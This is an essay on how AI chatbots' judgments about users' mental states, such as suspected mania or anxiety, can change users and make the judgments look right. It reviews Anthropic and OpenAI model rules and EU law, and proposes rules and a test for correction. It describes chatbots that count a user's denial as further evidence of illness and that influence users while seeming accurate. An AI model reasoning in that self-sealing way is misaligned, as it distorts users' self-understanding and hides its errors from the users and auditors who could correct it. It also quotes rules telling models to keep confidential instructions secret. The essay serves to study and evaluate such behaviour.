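The philosopher Ian Hacking used almost the same term as Goffman for a slower process. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) argues that experts often change people by classifying them. The classification then no longer quite fits, and the experts have to revise it.

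Hacking's easiest example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared and some psychiatrists began to diagnose it. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists came to expect this, and therapists worked to draw out more. They also decided that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood, which patients had repressed, and patients "obligingly retrieved the memories". In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for people with split personalities, as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

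Hacking doesn't think a name does all this alone. Clinics, talk shows, training weekends and popular beliefs about abuse all contributed, and so did sceptics. When a patient told one doctor in Ontario that she had multiple personalities, he asked for her health insurance card and said he was treating the person named on it and nobody else. Hacking thinks a patient who accepted this doctor's view would probably have become a very different person from one whose doctor believed in multiple personalities.

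In looping as Goffman describes it, an inmate fights the institution, and needn't accept its opinion of him or even know it. This can take less than a minute and leaves the institution's categories as they were. Hacking's looping effects take years and change the categories, because patients adopt the description and begin to live by it. Tsou (2025) gives depression as an example. People with the diagnosis may come to act as the stereotype suggests, and psychiatrists may then have to revise the diagnosis to match.

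Chatbots could produce both effects. The man who loses his temper is an example of Goffman's loop. If chatbots told millions of users that they were "dysregulated", many of them might start using the word about themselves, and companies might train later models on what they wrote. That would be a looping effect in Hacking's sense, though this is still speculation.

### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

The most famous study of how a psychiatric label affects staff can no longer be relied on. *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (Rosenhan, 1973) reports that eight sane people, including Rosenhan, gained admission to 12 American hospitals by saying they heard voices, which were often unclear but seemed to say "empty", "hollow" and "thud". After admission, they behaved normally and said the voices had stopped. The hospitals kept them for 7 to 52 days, 19 on average. The diagnosis was schizophrenia in every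 case but one, and on discharge it became schizophrenia "in remission". According to Rosenhan, the staff never found anyone out, although 35 of the 118 patients on the admissions wards during the first three stays voiced suspicions.

Rosenhan gives several examples of staff reading illness into ordinary behaviour. The pseudopatients took notes openly, and nurses wrote daily in the record of one of them that the "patient engages in writing behavior". A nurse asked a man who was pacing the corridor whether he was nervous, and he told her he was bored. When a real patient became upset after being mistreated by an attendant, nurses usually attributed this to the illness. He writes that staff never considered that they or the hospital might have caused a patient's behaviour. If his account is accurate, this is a clear case of Goffman's looping.

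In a follow-up, Rosenhan warned a teaching hospital, whose staff doubted that they would make such mistakes, to expect one or more pseudopatients within three months. He sent none, but of the 193 new patients that staff then rated, 41 were judged with high confidence to be pseudopatients by at least one staff member. Twenty-three were suspected by at least one psychiatrist, and 19 were suspected by both a psychiatrist and another staff member.

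This is less damning than it looks, because the staff were acting on false information that he had given them. Anyone who trusted him had good reason to become more suspicious. He also gives no figure for how many patients the same staff would have suspected without the warning, so the follow-up can't show how much difference the warning made.

The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer strongly criticised the main study. *More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer, 1976) argues that it proves something unsurprising, that psychiatrists don't detect people who fake symptoms. Ruscio (2015) summarises what may be Spitzer's best argument, which is that hospitals rarely discharged anyone as "in remission", so the staff who used this label must have noticed that the pseudopatients had no symptoms. Their judgment therefore did respond to what they saw. The label was also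 a sensible conclusion about somebody who said that he used to hear voices and now didn't.

More serious doubts came from the journalist Susannah Cahalan, who went through Rosenhan's files for her book *The Great Pretender* (2019). According to Undark's review (2019), she could find only two of the people he had recruited, and their accounts differed from his in important ways. Rosenhan had dropped one of them, Harry Lando, from the study on what the New York Journal of Books review calls "flimsy grounds", so Lando wasn't among the eight.

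Pulse Uganda reports that Rosenhan's notes don't support some of his statistics, such as the 71 percent of doctors who walked on with "head averted" when a pseudopatient spoke to them. His medical file also contradicts his claim that the voices were the only symptom anyone reported. This matters because a doctor who hears of more symptoms has more reason to admit the patient. Rybakowski (2023) notes that Cahalan couldn't confirm who most of the participants were. Nobody else can check what Rosenhan wrote about them, though this doesn't prove that he invented them.

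The numbers are therefore useless as evidence of how often staff misread normal behaviour, and the follow-up deserves little more trust because it also depends on Rosenhan's word. "Writing behavior" is still a good illustration of the mistake, as the roundabouts are. Robin Winkler, an Australian psychologist, published two similar studies in 1974. According to Psychiatric Times, the psychiatrist Neil McConaghy objected that Winkler hadn't allowed for observer bias. People who enter a hospital to expose its prejudices may well see what they expect to see, just as they suspect the staff of doing.

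### One interview with two labels

Ellen Langer and Robert Abelson avoided most of these problems in *A Patient by Any Other Name* (1974). They showed clinicians a videotaped interview with a man who had recently applied for a job. They told half the clinicians that he was a job applicant and the other half that he was a patient, then asked everyone how well adjusted he seemed. Clinicians with a psychoanalytic background thought him significantly more disturbed when told he was a patient. Behaviour therapists found him fairly well adjusted under either label.

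Everybody watched the same tape, so the label must have caused the difference. A small difference would have been reasonable, since patients are more likely than job applicants to have psychological problems. But the label hardly affected the behaviour therapists, who had the same information, which suggests that training can reduce the effect.

The man on the tape couldn't hear what anyone called him, so the experiment shows only that a label changes how observers interpret behaviour. In a live conversation, the label can also change the behaviour, as when interrogators who expected guilt made innocent suspects sound defensive. A chatbot could make the man with the roundabouts angry and then read too much into his anger.

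### Four things a judgment can change

The July 2026 preprint *Mental AI* separates these effects by distinguishing four things that may change after a system acts on an inference about someone's mind.

| What may change | In the roundabouts example |
|---|---|
| Mental state | The man becomes angry |
| Self-interpretation and report | He begins to wonder whether he is manic, and says so |
| Expression and behaviour | He writes longer messages, later at night |
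| Social and institutional treatment | The system stores a note about mania and answers him more warily next week |

A judgment about a user's mental state can change the user's feelings, self-beliefs, behaviour or treatment by others without changing all of them. A man judged manic may be furious and still certain that he isn't manic. Another user may accept the label without feeling any different, and a third may reject it but be treated differently anyway. Goffman's patients who put on symptoms for the student nurses changed their behaviour and perhaps nothing else.

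In words, the preprint's equations describe one round of an exchange like this:

1. The system infers a mental state from the person's behaviour, their reports about themselves and their circumstances.
2. This inference and the context determine the system's reply, and any decision that an institution makes.
3. The person's next mental state depends on their present one, the reply, the decision, their circumstances and outside influences.
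4. Their next report about themselves depends on their new mental state, but also directly on the reply, the decision, their circumstances and outside influences.
5. Their new circumstances depend on their old ones, the decision and the reply.
6. Their next behaviour depends on their new mental state, report and circumstances, and again on outside influences.

The system then starts again, using behaviour, reports and circumstances that its own reply helped to produce.

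In the fourth step, a reply can change what someone says about their mental state without changing the state itself. No equation links the inference directly to the person's report, because a hidden inference has no effect until the system or somebody else acts on it. The inference can still affect the report if the person is never told about it. If the chatbot became slow and careful with the man without mentioning mania, that could also annoy him, and he wouldn't know why.

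The equations contain no numbers. They list possible causes, and the preprint leaves it to experiments to find out which of them matter.

### How a wrong system comes to look right

Researchers test the accuracy of a system's judgments by comparing them with other evidence, such as a questionnaire or a doctor's opinion. *Mental AI* uses the term "criterion endogeneity" for the problem that arises when acting on a judgment has changed that evidence. In its main example, a system judges that a user is anxious, then describes his ambiguous experiences as anxiety, advises him to avoid things, and keeps asking about anxiety. Later he reports more anxiety. The system may have been right all along, it may have made him anxious, or it may have taught him to use the word.

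Suppose a system judges 100 users to be anxious and is right about 30 of them. It treats all 100 this way for a month. By then 20 of the other 70 have become anxious, and another 15 feel the same as before but now call their tiredness or excitement anxiety. If the original 30 are still anxious, 65 of the 100 will agree with the system. A company that surveyed them would find an accuracy of 65 percent. The system was right about only 30 percent, has learned nothing since, and has made 20 people worse. (These figures are invented.)

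A helpful system can appear to fail for the same reason. R. S. Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, imagines a system that correctly predicts someone will withdraw from other people and then helps prevent it, which makes the prediction look false. If the system with the 100 users had calmed 20 of the 30 anxious ones and left everyone else as they were, only 10 would have agreed with it at the end of the month.

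The problem is more serious for some ways of checking a judgment than for others. A thermometer reading means the same thing whether or not the patient accepts that he has a fever, but a report of anxiety depends partly on whether the person has come to think of the feeling as anxiety. Physical measurements can be affected too. A sleep tracker would correctly record the man's late night, but he was awake because he was arguing with the chatbot.

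His case also shows that agreement with the chatbot's judgment can rise on one measure and fall on another. His behaviour has become more like mania, but he denies being manic more firmly than before. A company would think the chatbot was right if it scored the transcript, but wrong if it sent him a questionnaire.

### Telling detection from influence

*Mental AI* sets out ten predictions, each with a comparison to test it and a result that would weaken it. Five directly concern chatbots.

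| Question | Comparison | Result that would weaken the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Does hearing a judgment change what people say about themselves? | Some people hear it, some don't, and some hear several possible explanations | No shift beyond people saying what they think the researchers want |
| Does acting on a judgment make it look more accurate? | Evidence from people the system has influenced, against evidence from assessors who haven't seen the judgment | Agreement rises equally on both |
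| Are people easier to influence when their feelings are unclear to them? | Clear against ambiguous feelings | The same effect in both |
| Does memory make a judgment harder to correct? | A system that remembers many sessions, against a single session | No difference once the content and exposure match |
| Does authority matter? | The same judgment as an official assessment or as optional advice | No difference in what people do |

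These are proposals, and the preprint reports no new data, but it cites experiments on parts of the process. In one, job applicants who expected an algorithm to assess their interview gave shorter answers and did less to create a false impression than those who expected a person. In others, biased AI output changed people's later perceptual, emotional and social judgments. The preprint leaves open whether it also changes their judgments about themselves. It also states that its central claim would fail if independent checks led to the same conclusions as checks on people the system had influenced, so the theory is at least falsifiable in Popper's sense.

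Checks on the system's judgment have to be independent of it. As Kim points out, a doctor who has already seen the judgment isn't an independent assessor. A new questionnaire doesn't help much either if the person has spent weeks discussing their feelings in the system's terms.

### When the user comes to agree

Suppose the man finally writes, "All right, maybe I am a bit manic." With the invented rates used earlier, this admission raises a suspicion from 10 percent to about 31 percent. But those rates applied to a single neutral question. After the AI has insisted for an hour, perhaps 60 percent of ill users and 40 percent of well ones would give in. The likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 1.5, and the suspicion should rise only to about 14 percent.

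A user's agreement is stronger evidence when the user adds something that the chatbot couldn't have prompted. Freud counted a patient's "yes" only if new memories followed, but the patients in Hacking's example produced exactly the memories that their therapists' theory predicted. If the man checks his phone bill and finds that he rang colleagues at four in the morning on five nights last week, that is better evidence, because he made those calls before the chatbot said anything.

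To find out whether users' agreement generally means that a system was right, researchers could combine several of the preprint's suggestions. They would take some users whom the system judges to be anxious and some whom it doesn't. They would tell a random half of each group that they seem anxious and say nothing to the rest. A month later, an interviewer who doesn't know who is in which group would ask all of them how they feel. The results might look like this:

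| Share who say they are anxious | Not told | Told they seem anxious |
|---|---|---|
| System judged them anxious | 30% | 50% |
| System didn't judge them anxious | 10% | 30% |

Among people who were told nothing, those the system judged anxious were 20 percentage points more likely to say they were anxious, so the system does detect something. Telling people they seemed anxious added another 20 points in both groups, which is influence. In ordinary use, a company sees only the people the system judged anxious and told, 50 percent of whom said they were anxious, and those it neither judged anxious nor told, 10 percent of whom did. The company might credit the whole 40-point gap to detection when half of it is influence. If both figures in the "not told" column had been 10 percent, the system would have detected nothing, but users it told would still have been more likely to agree with it.

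Researchers would struggle to justify telling well people that they seem ill, or saying nothing to someone who may be in a manic episode. They might run this experiment with a mild label such as "tired". For mania, they could have a clinician assess people before the chatbot says anything about their state of mind. This would measure how well the chatbot detects mania, but not how its comments influence people.

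Nobody can run such an experiment on one man in one evening. But the chatbot's mention of mania could not have influenced the messages he wrote before it, and older ones would be especially useful. If he was already writing about roundabouts in capital letters last spring, and has been well ever since, the capital letters are hardly a sign of mania.

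## Rules for keeping an AI's judgments open to correction

The companies that make chatbots have rules about users' mental states, and European law adds more. Most of the companies' rules cover how a chatbot should raise a worry, with much less on what it should do when the user says the chatbot is wrong.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

In its system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid "making claims about any individual's mental state, conditions, or motivation", including the user's, because Claude depends on what the user types and can't verify it. Claude also mustn't name a diagnosis the user hasn't brought up, and attributing someone's low mood to "depression", even in passing, counts as diagnosing. But, as in the long conversation reminder of 2025, Anthropic also wants Claude to notice when someone is "unknowingly" showing symptoms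 of mania or psychosis and to share its concerns openly. To do that, Claude has to form a view of the user's mental state that the user doesn't share.

The two instructions are compatible if the ban covers only what Claude asserts. Claude could tell a user that it is worried about him because he has mentioned sleeping two hours a night and spending his savings. Anthropic seems to intend something like this, since it allows Claude to describe what a person is going through and suggest a doctor. But under that reading, Claude could still conclude that the man with the roundabouts is manic and stop engaging with his ideas, as long as it never used the word. He would then have less to object to than if Claude had called him manic.

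The point about verification is also ambiguous. If Claude can't verify what users type, it should be modest about its conclusions, but a model could just as easily treat the lack of verification as a reason to ignore the man's report that he slept eight hours.

Near the end of the same passage, Anthropic tells Claude not to treat "reasonable disagreements" with it as detachment from reality. This is the nearest thing to a rule against self-sealing, and a model that followed it wouldn't count "I'm not manic" as a symptom. But Claude decides which disagreements are reasonable, and a model that already suspects a delusion will probably find the user's disagreement unreasonable. It would be safer to tell Claude that disagreement is never a sign of illness by itself.

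Another instruction works against correction. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation" when it raises such a concern. This presumably spares an unwell person a list of his own strange remarks, but he may never learn which remarks caused the worry and so be unable to explain them. When Lee was deluded, GPT-5.2 Instant at least quoted his words back to him.

The rules also differ between models. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, keeps the rule that Claude can't diagnose anyone but has no general ban on claims about the user's mental state. Under this prompt, if the model suspects a crisis, it should express concern and offer resources instead of asking "safety assessment questions". Opus 5 also answers some questions sent to a Fable model, such as ones about cybersecurity, so the rules can change from one message to the next.

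In June, Anthropic told Claude Fable 5 never to ask anyone to keep talking to it, and never to thank people merely for reaching out. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 unfortunately omits this instruction. It offered some protection against dependence without requiring Claude to decide who was dependent, so no user could be affected by a mistaken judgment.

Such instructions have some effect. When Anthropic used its chat app to test Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful content. That result doesn't measure how often the model makes claims about users' minds, or whether it withdraws them.

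### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public document that defines how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*). The October 2025 version contains much the same two instructions as Anthropic's prompt. Models should try to recognise potential signs of delusion or mania, but avoid giving diagnoses or pretending to know what a user is going through.

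OpenAI's models rank instructions by five levels of authority, which its *Model Release Notes* list as root, system, developer, user and guideline. The instruction to look for signs of mania is root-level, so nobody can override it in a conversation. The instruction to avoid diagnoses is only user-level, so a company that builds an app on the model can switch it off. Switching it off makes sense when a user asks "does this sound like mania to you?", but it would be more worrying in a wellness app whose developer tells the model to assess everybody.

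OpenAI's examples are better than its general statements. In one, a user feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants to fly to Iceland tomorrow to "connect the final dots". In the reply OpenAI approves, the model mentions his energy, his lack of sleep and a possibly impulsive decision, then suggests rest and a talk with a professional or someone he loves, without calling him manic. He could correct most of the reply by explaining that he had been working nights and had planned the trip for a year.

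In another example, a user believes that newscasters can read his thoughts. In the approved reply, the model asks whether he has ever thought something that the newscasters didn't mention. This is Popper's demand in friendlier language, since it invites him to look for a case that would count against his belief. OpenAI has no matching example in which a user asks what would count against the model's belief about him.

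All of these examples stop after the model's first reply. In one, a user has lost his job, can't pay his rent, and asks where he can buy a rope. OpenAI wants the model to express concern for his safety and suggest a crisis line, and it rejects a reply that offers sympathy and then directs him to a hardware store. The caution is justified, but a man who is losing his flat may need the rope to tie a mattress to a car roof, and OpenAI doesn't explain what the model should do if he says so.

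OpenAI is much more trusting about users' intentions. If a user's intention is unclear and nothing else rules out the request, the model should typically assume good intentions and comply. It should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" to decide whether to refuse. Someone who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre should get the answer, about 4.19 cubic metres, without being asked whether they plan to build it. If they have said they want to build it, the model should refuse.

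The rule makes good sense. Almost everyone would answer "no" if asked whether they intended to build a bomb, even if they did, so the answer would provide almost no evidence of intent. An unprompted admission is strong evidence because innocent people rarely make one. The rule works less well for illness, because a person in a manic episode may have no bad intention to admit and may still come to harm if the model books the flight.

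OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries list no change to the passages on delusion and mania, though the August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced the December update, which added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When a credible risk arises with a teenager, the model should intervene early and encourage the teenager to involve parents or other trusted adults. If age prediction mistakes an adult for a teenager, the model could therefore advise him to talk to his parents.

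### What European law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them, which can include other people's opinions of them. In the Nowak case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. A stored note that a user seems manic would very probably be personal data too, and also health data, which has stricter protection. The company must take reasonable steps to keep the note accurate. The user can ask to see it, have it corrected and, in many circumstances, have it erased. If he disputes its accuracy, he can also ask the company to restrict how it uses the note while it checks.

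The right to correction works better for facts than for opinions. A passport can settle a dispute over a date of birth, but the company could answer that "user seems manic" accurately records what its system concluded. In Nowak, the court held that a candidate can't use this right to fix wrong answers after an exam. The man with the roundabouts might do better to use his right to complete the record and ask the company to add that he always writes this way about junctions.

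The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Exceptions include explicit consent, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene, present their case, and contest the decision. Telling a user he seems manic probably isn't such a decision, but closing his account might be. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a distress flag could count if the staff who review it nearly always follow it, although no court seems to have considered this.

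Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argued that the GDPR protects the data people hand over better than it protects people from what companies infer about them. They proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. A company would have to show in advance that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to its purpose, and that its methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference as unreasonable.

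The roundabouts example would probably meet none of these requirements. Capital letters are a poor basis for inferring mania, the conversation was about traffic, and even a good detector would mostly raise false alarms. Chatbots draw too many inferences for any company to justify each one beforehand. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, about three quarters of the assistant's messages attributed some mental state to the user. The right, which is still only a proposal, mostly avoids this problem because it covers only high-risk inferences, so a remark like "that sounds frustrating" would need no justification.

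The EU AI Act's rules on inferring emotions and intentions cover only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer emotions this way in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it classes emotion recognition as high-risk, and since August 2026 anyone using such a system has generally had to inform the people exposed to it. The fuller obligations for high-risk systems were also due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest.

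According to the Commission's guidelines, the Act's emotion rules cover inferring emotion from how someone types, but not from what they write. A chatbot can therefore read anger into the man's capital letters without triggering the rules, but they would apply if it read anger into his tone of voice.

### Saying beforehand what would change the judgment

Neither the companies' instructions nor these laws require a chatbot to become less confident when a user gives it a good reason to. Five further rules might help. The first applies to chatbots the advice Popper gave analysts.

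A chatbot should state what would count against its judgment before the user answers. It can do this in a couple of sentences, such as "You've written forty messages since midnight, and I wondered whether you're getting any sleep. If you are, feel free to ignore this." If the user then says they slept eight hours and the chatbot keeps raising the concern, anyone reading the transcript can see that it ignored the condition it set.

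People can lie to meet a stated condition, as when a manic user who wants his flight booked says that he has slept. In its child-safety instructions, Anthropic addresses this problem by telling Claude to explain a refusal by citing the principle behind it, never the cues Claude noticed, because describing the boundary "teaches how to reframe around it". The same instructions are deliberately one-sided. If Claude finds itself reinterpreting a request to make it appropriate, it should treat that as a signal to refuse.

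For requests that might help someone abuse a child, the model is probably right to keep secret what would change its judgment, since a wrongly refused user loses little. Mania is different, because a user who lies about his sleep mostly endangers himself, and he could end the conversation just as easily by closing the window. Where secrecy is necessary, the model could still write down its conditions before the user replies, in a record he doesn't see. An auditor could then compare that record with what the model did.

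### Never counting both yes and no as confirmation

If a user's admission would make a chatbot more confident in a judgment about him, some other reply must make it at least slightly less confident. So a company could forbid its models to count a user's denial as support for a judgment that his agreement would also have supported.

The rule should apply to the bare denial, and the chatbot can separately weigh whatever comes with it. Suppose the man replies, "I'm not manic, I'm the only person the traffic lights talk to." This reply should make the chatbot more worried, and a simple yes might too. But the reason to worry about his reply is what he said about the traffic lights, which would be just as worrying in a message that didn't mention mania.

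A better objection is that the rule requires very little. A model could comply by lowering its confidence from 90 to 89.9 percent and continuing as before, or by ignoring every reply. The rule would have stopped Spee's witch-hunters without ensuring that the accused got a fair hearing.

### Requiring independent evidence before discounting a denial

A stricter rule would let a chatbot give a user's denial less weight than usual only if it has evidence other than the denial itself, as a doctor does when a patient denies that their arm is paralysed. The chatbot would need to be able to cite that evidence, such as messages sent at every hour of the night or an earlier remark about emptying a savings account.

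Chatbots seldom have such evidence, so in practice the rule could mean believing nearly everyone. That would suit the man with the roundabouts but could fail someone who plays down a real episode, as the simulated manic users did in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit. Those users also mentioned other people's worries, however, which a chatbot following this rule could have used. It would miss only ill users whose messages give no other cause for concern, and a chatbot following any other text-based rule would probably miss them too.

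The harder problem is deciding what counts as independent evidence. A chatbot might find "possible mania" in its stored memory and treat it as a second opinion, even though the same model wrote the note in an earlier conversation. A company that adopted this rule would have to require its models to trace each piece of evidence back to something the user did or reported, and to count that act or report only once.

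### Talking about the claim or the behaviour

Anthropic's ban on claims about mental states and OpenAI's Iceland example both suggest a fourth rule, which is that a chatbot should discuss what a person has claimed or done rather than his mental state. If a man thinks his roundabout will end traffic jams forever, the chatbot can ask how it would handle rush hour. If he has been awake for two nights, it can mention his lack of sleep. He can correct the chatbot on either point far more easily than he can correct a remark about his mental state.

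Acting on a judgment without stating it can turn into evasion. A user who notices that the chatbot has become slow and careful, and keeps bringing up rest, may guess that it has judged him to be ill. He then has to bring up illness himself to deny it. He might reasonably prefer a chatbot that told him its judgment directly.

People also sometimes need the word. Someone who has never heard of mania can't look it up, ask a doctor about it or recognise it next time, which is close to Fricker's hermeneutical injustice. Anthropic lets Claude use a diagnostic label once the user has raised it, but this helps only people who already know the label. (It also creates a small oddity, since a user who writes "my wife thinks I'm manic, but I'm not" has raised it.)

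The rule should probably let a chatbot name a condition as one possibility among several, along with the facts that suggested it. For example, the chatbot could say, "A few nights like this can come from stress, a new medicine or sometimes mania, and a doctor could help you work out which." This mentions mania without saying that the user has it. If he asks directly whether the chatbot thinks he is manic, it should answer, because dodging the question would leave its judgment in place without giving him a chance to correct it.

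### Seeing, contesting and erasing the judgment

The other rules don't help with a judgment that the user can't see. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early way of showing users what a model assumes about them. The researchers trained small classifiers to detect the estimates that Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, forms of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The classifiers used the model's internal activity, and a dashboard displayed the results beside the chat. Users could also change an estimate, which changed the model's answers. Nineteen people tried the dashboard, and they generally liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control.

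None of the four estimates concerned a mental state. A display that could show "probably manic" would have to be trained on examples of manic users, and someone would have to decide which users were manic. Seeing the label might also upset users or change how they behave. But the study showed that, at least in a small model, a company can find some of the system's estimates about a user and let the user change them.

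Products have since made stored notes easier to edit. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 25 August 2026 explain that users can see everything Claude remembers in a list of topics and edit or delete any item. Claude's memory leaves out health and beliefs unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics. That default protects most people better than editing does, because they don't have to find and dispute notes that were never stored.

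Other parts of the system are still hard to inspect. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, asked Claude about a section missing from its published system prompt. Claude replied that Anthropic adds blocks that aren't on the public page, including notes on the memory system, depending on which features are on. In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to keep confidential instructions private and, unless authorised, to avoid confirming or denying that such instructions exist. A user who asks a company's app "did somebody tell you to look for mania?" may therefore get no answer. OpenAI forbids its models to apply instructions quietly in a way that would mislead the user, except when those instructions are explicitly marked as confidential.

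The best argument against letting users erase everything is that someone in a manic episode may delete the note about her last one because she feels great and resents the reminder. But a user who is well may delete the same note because she is tired of a chatbot that keeps mentioning one bad month, and the company can't tell the two cases apart from the deletion alone. It could let users delete ordinary memories at once but keep a few serious safety notes for a fixed period, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. It should tell users that such notes exist and let them ask a human to review one.

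### When a denial may cost a life

A serious objection to all five rules is that people who are planning suicide may hide it, and people in a manic episode may sincerely believe they are well. If a chatbot waits for evidence that could have gone the other way, or softens its view whenever someone denies being in danger, it may give up on the person who needs help. Robert's practitioner talked him into agreeing that he wouldn't have killed himself that night, and he later came back after an overdose.

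The answer is that a chatbot doesn't need to be confident that someone is ill before it offers help. Suppose that an action does a certain amount of good if the person is ill and a certain amount of harm if he is well, and that p is the probability that he is ill. The action is worth taking when

p × good > (1 − p) × harm

which is the same as

p > harm / (harm + good)

An action that has little downside and might save someone is therefore worth taking even if it is very unlikely to do so. The following figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.

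| Action | Harm if he is well | Good if he is ill | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning sleep and where to get help | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Declining to book tomorrow's flight | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Sending emergency services to his home | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Restricting his account | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Telling him that he is manic | 20 | 5 | 80% |

Telling the user that he is manic has the highest threshold because, once the chatbot has mentioned his sleep and suggested a doctor, the diagnosis does hardly any further good and may well end the conversation.

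With the assumed detector from earlier, a flag meant a 5.9 percent chance that the user showed signs of psychosis or mania, and a denial lowered this to about 5.0 percent. Both figures are well above 1 percent and far below 80, so the chatbot should offer help before the denial, can leave the offer open afterward, and should not tell him he is manic at either point. It doesn't need to explain the denial away, because nothing it should do depends on his being wrong. The chatbot could say, "Fair enough, you know your own sleep. If that changes, it's worth ringing your doctor," which accepts his answer and still tells him where to get help.

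An offer of help can be an accusation. A user who asks about traffic lights and gets a crisis line number will understand that the chatbot thinks he may be in crisis. GPT-5.2 Instant had the same effect when it assured a user that they weren't broken. An offer does less damage if it refers to something the user said and is made only once. A tenth offer greatly irritates a well person and is unlikely to add much for an ill one, so the threshold for offering help should rise with each repetition unless the user reports something new.

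Some users will want a chatbot to keep to its judgment even when they deny it. A woman with bipolar disorder might tell a chatbot, while she is well, "If I write to you at four in the morning three nights running, tell me I may be getting manic, and don't be put off if I say I feel great." If she later denies it, the chatbot can weigh her earlier instruction against the denial. Psychiatrists sometimes call such arrangements Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. The arrangement also meets Popper's requirement that criteria be set in advance, because she chose the signs while she was well. A good reason for the late messages, such as jet lag, should still count against the judgment.

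Offering help can't be separated from asserting a diagnosis when the person can't refuse the help. Nobody can send an ambulance to a man's home tentatively. He may be frightened, his neighbours will see, and if armed police come instead of paramedics he may be in danger. But he could die while others wait for certainty, so the threshold must be far below 80 percent. In the Model Spec, OpenAI avoids the problem in one case by leaving the decision to the user. When a user reports a stranger lingering outside the house, the model should tell him to call emergency services, and OpenAI marks a reply announcing that the model is contacting the police as overstepping. This approach works for a user who wants to be safe, but not for one who has decided to die.

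If a company calls emergency services because a user may be suicidal, it should rely on what the user has said or done, such as naming a method and a time. It should not treat a denial as proof of danger or as a reason to stop. A human should make the decision and record the reasons before the call, so that someone can check them later. An advantage of calling is that paramedics can see the user, which gives them much better evidence than a chatbot has. Some calls will still be mistakes, and an apology won't undo them.

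Restricting an account is a smaller intrusion but harder to defend, because it is seldom urgent. The company can usually explain its reason first, let the user answer, and have a person review the case within a day or two. If it restricts the account without telling the user, it treats a suspicion as established and denies them the chance to reply.

A person may still hide a suicidal plan so well that his messages look like everyone else's. A chatbot with a low threshold for offering help may give him one kind sentence and a phone number, which he may ignore. It could do more for him only by doing the same to a very large number of people who write the same things and are fine.

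### A test with four replies

Researchers can measure whether a model follows any of these rules. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the company's standard safety tests cover suicide and self-harm, and in 2025 it decided to add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. All of these tests concern users in trouble. Researchers could add the experiment outlined earlier. In its three versions, the chatbot tells a user he seems manic, and he denies it, agrees, or denies it and describes his sleep. In a fourth version, he would ignore the remark and keep talking about roundabouts, and the chatbot would get the evidence about his sleep directly from a tracker.

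After each continuation, the researchers would ask a separate copy of the model how likely it is that the user is manic, so that the question doesn't affect the conversation. They would repeat this many times because a model's answers vary from run to run.

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are manic. When the AI suggests that they are manic, 60 of those 100 deny it, 15 admit it and 25 ignore the remark. Of the other 900, 720 deny it, 30 wrongly agree and 150 ignore the remark. The sleep record shows normal nights and is ten times as likely to come from a well user as from a manic one.

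| Continuation | What the figures justify | A self-sealing model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reply | 10% | 10% |
| Denial | 7.7% | 12% |
| Admission | 33% | 35% |
| Silence | 14% | 15% |
| Denial with a normal sleep record | 0.8% | 12% |

The self-sealing model's estimates look sensible individually but are inconsistent together. Its 35 percent after an admission is nearly right, and its 12 percent after a denial seems reasonable. But the average of its estimates after denial, admission and silence, weighted by how often users give each reply, is 13.6 percent, up from 10 percent before it asked. A consistent model's average would stay at 10 percent. The model's failure to respond to the sleep record is even more revealing, because the record should have lowered the estimate below 1 percent.

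A model could get a good result by accepting whatever users say, so the researchers would also need a version in which the sleep record shows two hours a night. In that version, the model's confidence that the man is manic should rise despite his denial. They should also check that the model still offers help when the probability of mania is low but high enough to make an offer worthwhile. They could then open a new conversation the next day, with memory switched on, and ask about roundabouts again. If the model accepted the man's sleep record in the evening but treats him as possibly manic again in the morning, the correction was not saved in the stored notes about him.
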